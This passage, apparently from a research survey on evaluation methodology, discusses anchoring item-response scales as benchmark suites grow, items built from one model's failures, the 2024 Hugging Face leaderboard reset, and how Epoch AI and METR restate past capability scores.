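| Leaderboard | 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Leaderboard | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Leaderboard | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU | 10 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| MMLU | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MMLU | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Holding the old values fixed costs almost nothing in accuracy compared with re-estimating everything, which is the most useful result for a growing suite. The advantage over simply averaging a random set of questions is modest, and on MMLU it disappears above ten questions per subject. (Some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions in all, so the last row is close to giving the whole test.)

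Choosing anchors by discrimination alone made the predictions much worse, because the most discriminating items covered only a narrow part of the range. On the leaderboard, 25 reference models gave unstable results and about 100 gave reliable ones, but 25 were enough on MMLU.

### Items chosen because a model failed

Habba and colleagues report results that are mildly encouraging, although they didn't set out to test items added because a particular model failed them. The builders of two of the leaderboard's datasets, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, had used older language models to filter out easy items, and that kind of selection evidently doesn't ruin the predictions for later models.

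The source model's estimated ability can change between rounds even when its performance on the original items does not. Suppose the shop's agent has an ability of 1.0 and passes 73 of 100 anchors of difficulty 0. The team adds 25 items built from the agent's failures. Outside models pass these items at the same rate as the anchors, so the new items also get a difficulty of 0, but the agent passes only half of them. Its overall pass rate drops to 68%, and its estimated ability falls to 0.78. The developer then retrains it on the 25 items until it passes 95% of them. Its estimated ability rises to 1.24, although it does no better than before on the other 100.

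Scores on the scale have risen by 0.46 even with every difficulty correct and every anchor intact. Items selected from one model's failures don't have the same difficulty for that model as for others. To compare rounds, a team should therefore exclude a model's own failures, and anything the model trained on, when estimating that model's ability.

The experiment also only simulated the passage of time. Habba and colleagues used existing answers and shuffled the order of the datasets, so no developer could retrain on the anchors between steps. Each dataset also had at least a hundred questions, whereas a failure family may have six. If those six test a skill that none of the old anchors involve, a model's results on the anchors are of little use for predicting how it will do on the six.

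A researcher could use the same data to answer part of the question without any new model runs. They could pick one of the 395 models as the source, collect the items it failed, attach them as if they were a new dataset, and compare the prediction errors for the source model, its close relatives and unrelated models.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) comes closest to a suite that grows from a model's failures and keeps a fixed scale. It calibrates a set of anchor items on a panel of models. When a new model is too strong or too weak for those items, a search generates new ones near the limit of that model's ability and places them on the same scale. In any design like this, other models also have to answer the new items, because one model's answers can't establish both its ability and the items' difficulty.

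A developer's models can also influence which items serve as anchors. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) avoids this by splitting the companies into two halves. It uses models from one half to find items that behave alike across model families, then scores models from the other half on those items. It does this to check close rankings on a single benchmark, but a team could choose its linking anchors the same way.

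### Starting again, or restating the past

In June 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, replaced every dataset in its leaderboard. The first version averaged scores on ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. By 2024 those scores had bunched together, as the title of Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* suggests. The second version used IFEval, MuSR, GPQA, MATH, BBH and MMLU-Pro.

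The scoring also changed. InfoQ (2024) reports that the second version rescaled each score so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100. On a test with four options per question, a model that gets 40% right would score 40 under the old rule and 20 under the new one. An average from the first version therefore can't be converted into one from the second, and a drop between them isn't evidence that the model got worse. Comparing scores across the two versions requires models that were tested on both.

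A clean break like this is honest and cheap, though it is of little use to a developer tracking its own progress.

The research group Epoch AI takes the opposite approach and recalculates past scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), treats each benchmark much like a single question on a test. It estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' capability together from the available results. The index now has 59 benchmarks, up from the 41 listed in an earlier version of Epoch AI's *Overview*, and scores for 264 models.

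Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that adding data can change a model's score even when nobody has tested that model again. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If new benchmarks showed a wider capability gap between those two models, their scores would still be 20 points apart, so each point would represent a larger difference in capability and the other models' scores would shift. Epoch AI says it may choose different fixed points in future.

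Finding faulty items can also change earlier scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI rescales those scores so that the highest achievable result counts as 100%, which turns a raw score of 40% into about 70%. If a model has taken both versions, Epoch AI uses only its score on the corrected one.

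Joint estimation needs enough models in common between the old and new benchmarks. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's index for internal use with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect that private data with Epoch AI's public data, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. Inflated benchmark scores also inflate the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index will overestimate some models if their developers have optimised for particular tests.

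Restated scores can confuse readers who remember the old ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both sets of estimates, labelled 1.0 and 1.1, and marks the second as current. A reader who finds GPT-5's horizon given as 138 minutes in one article and 214 in another can therefore see that the difference comes from a change in the suite rather than in the model.
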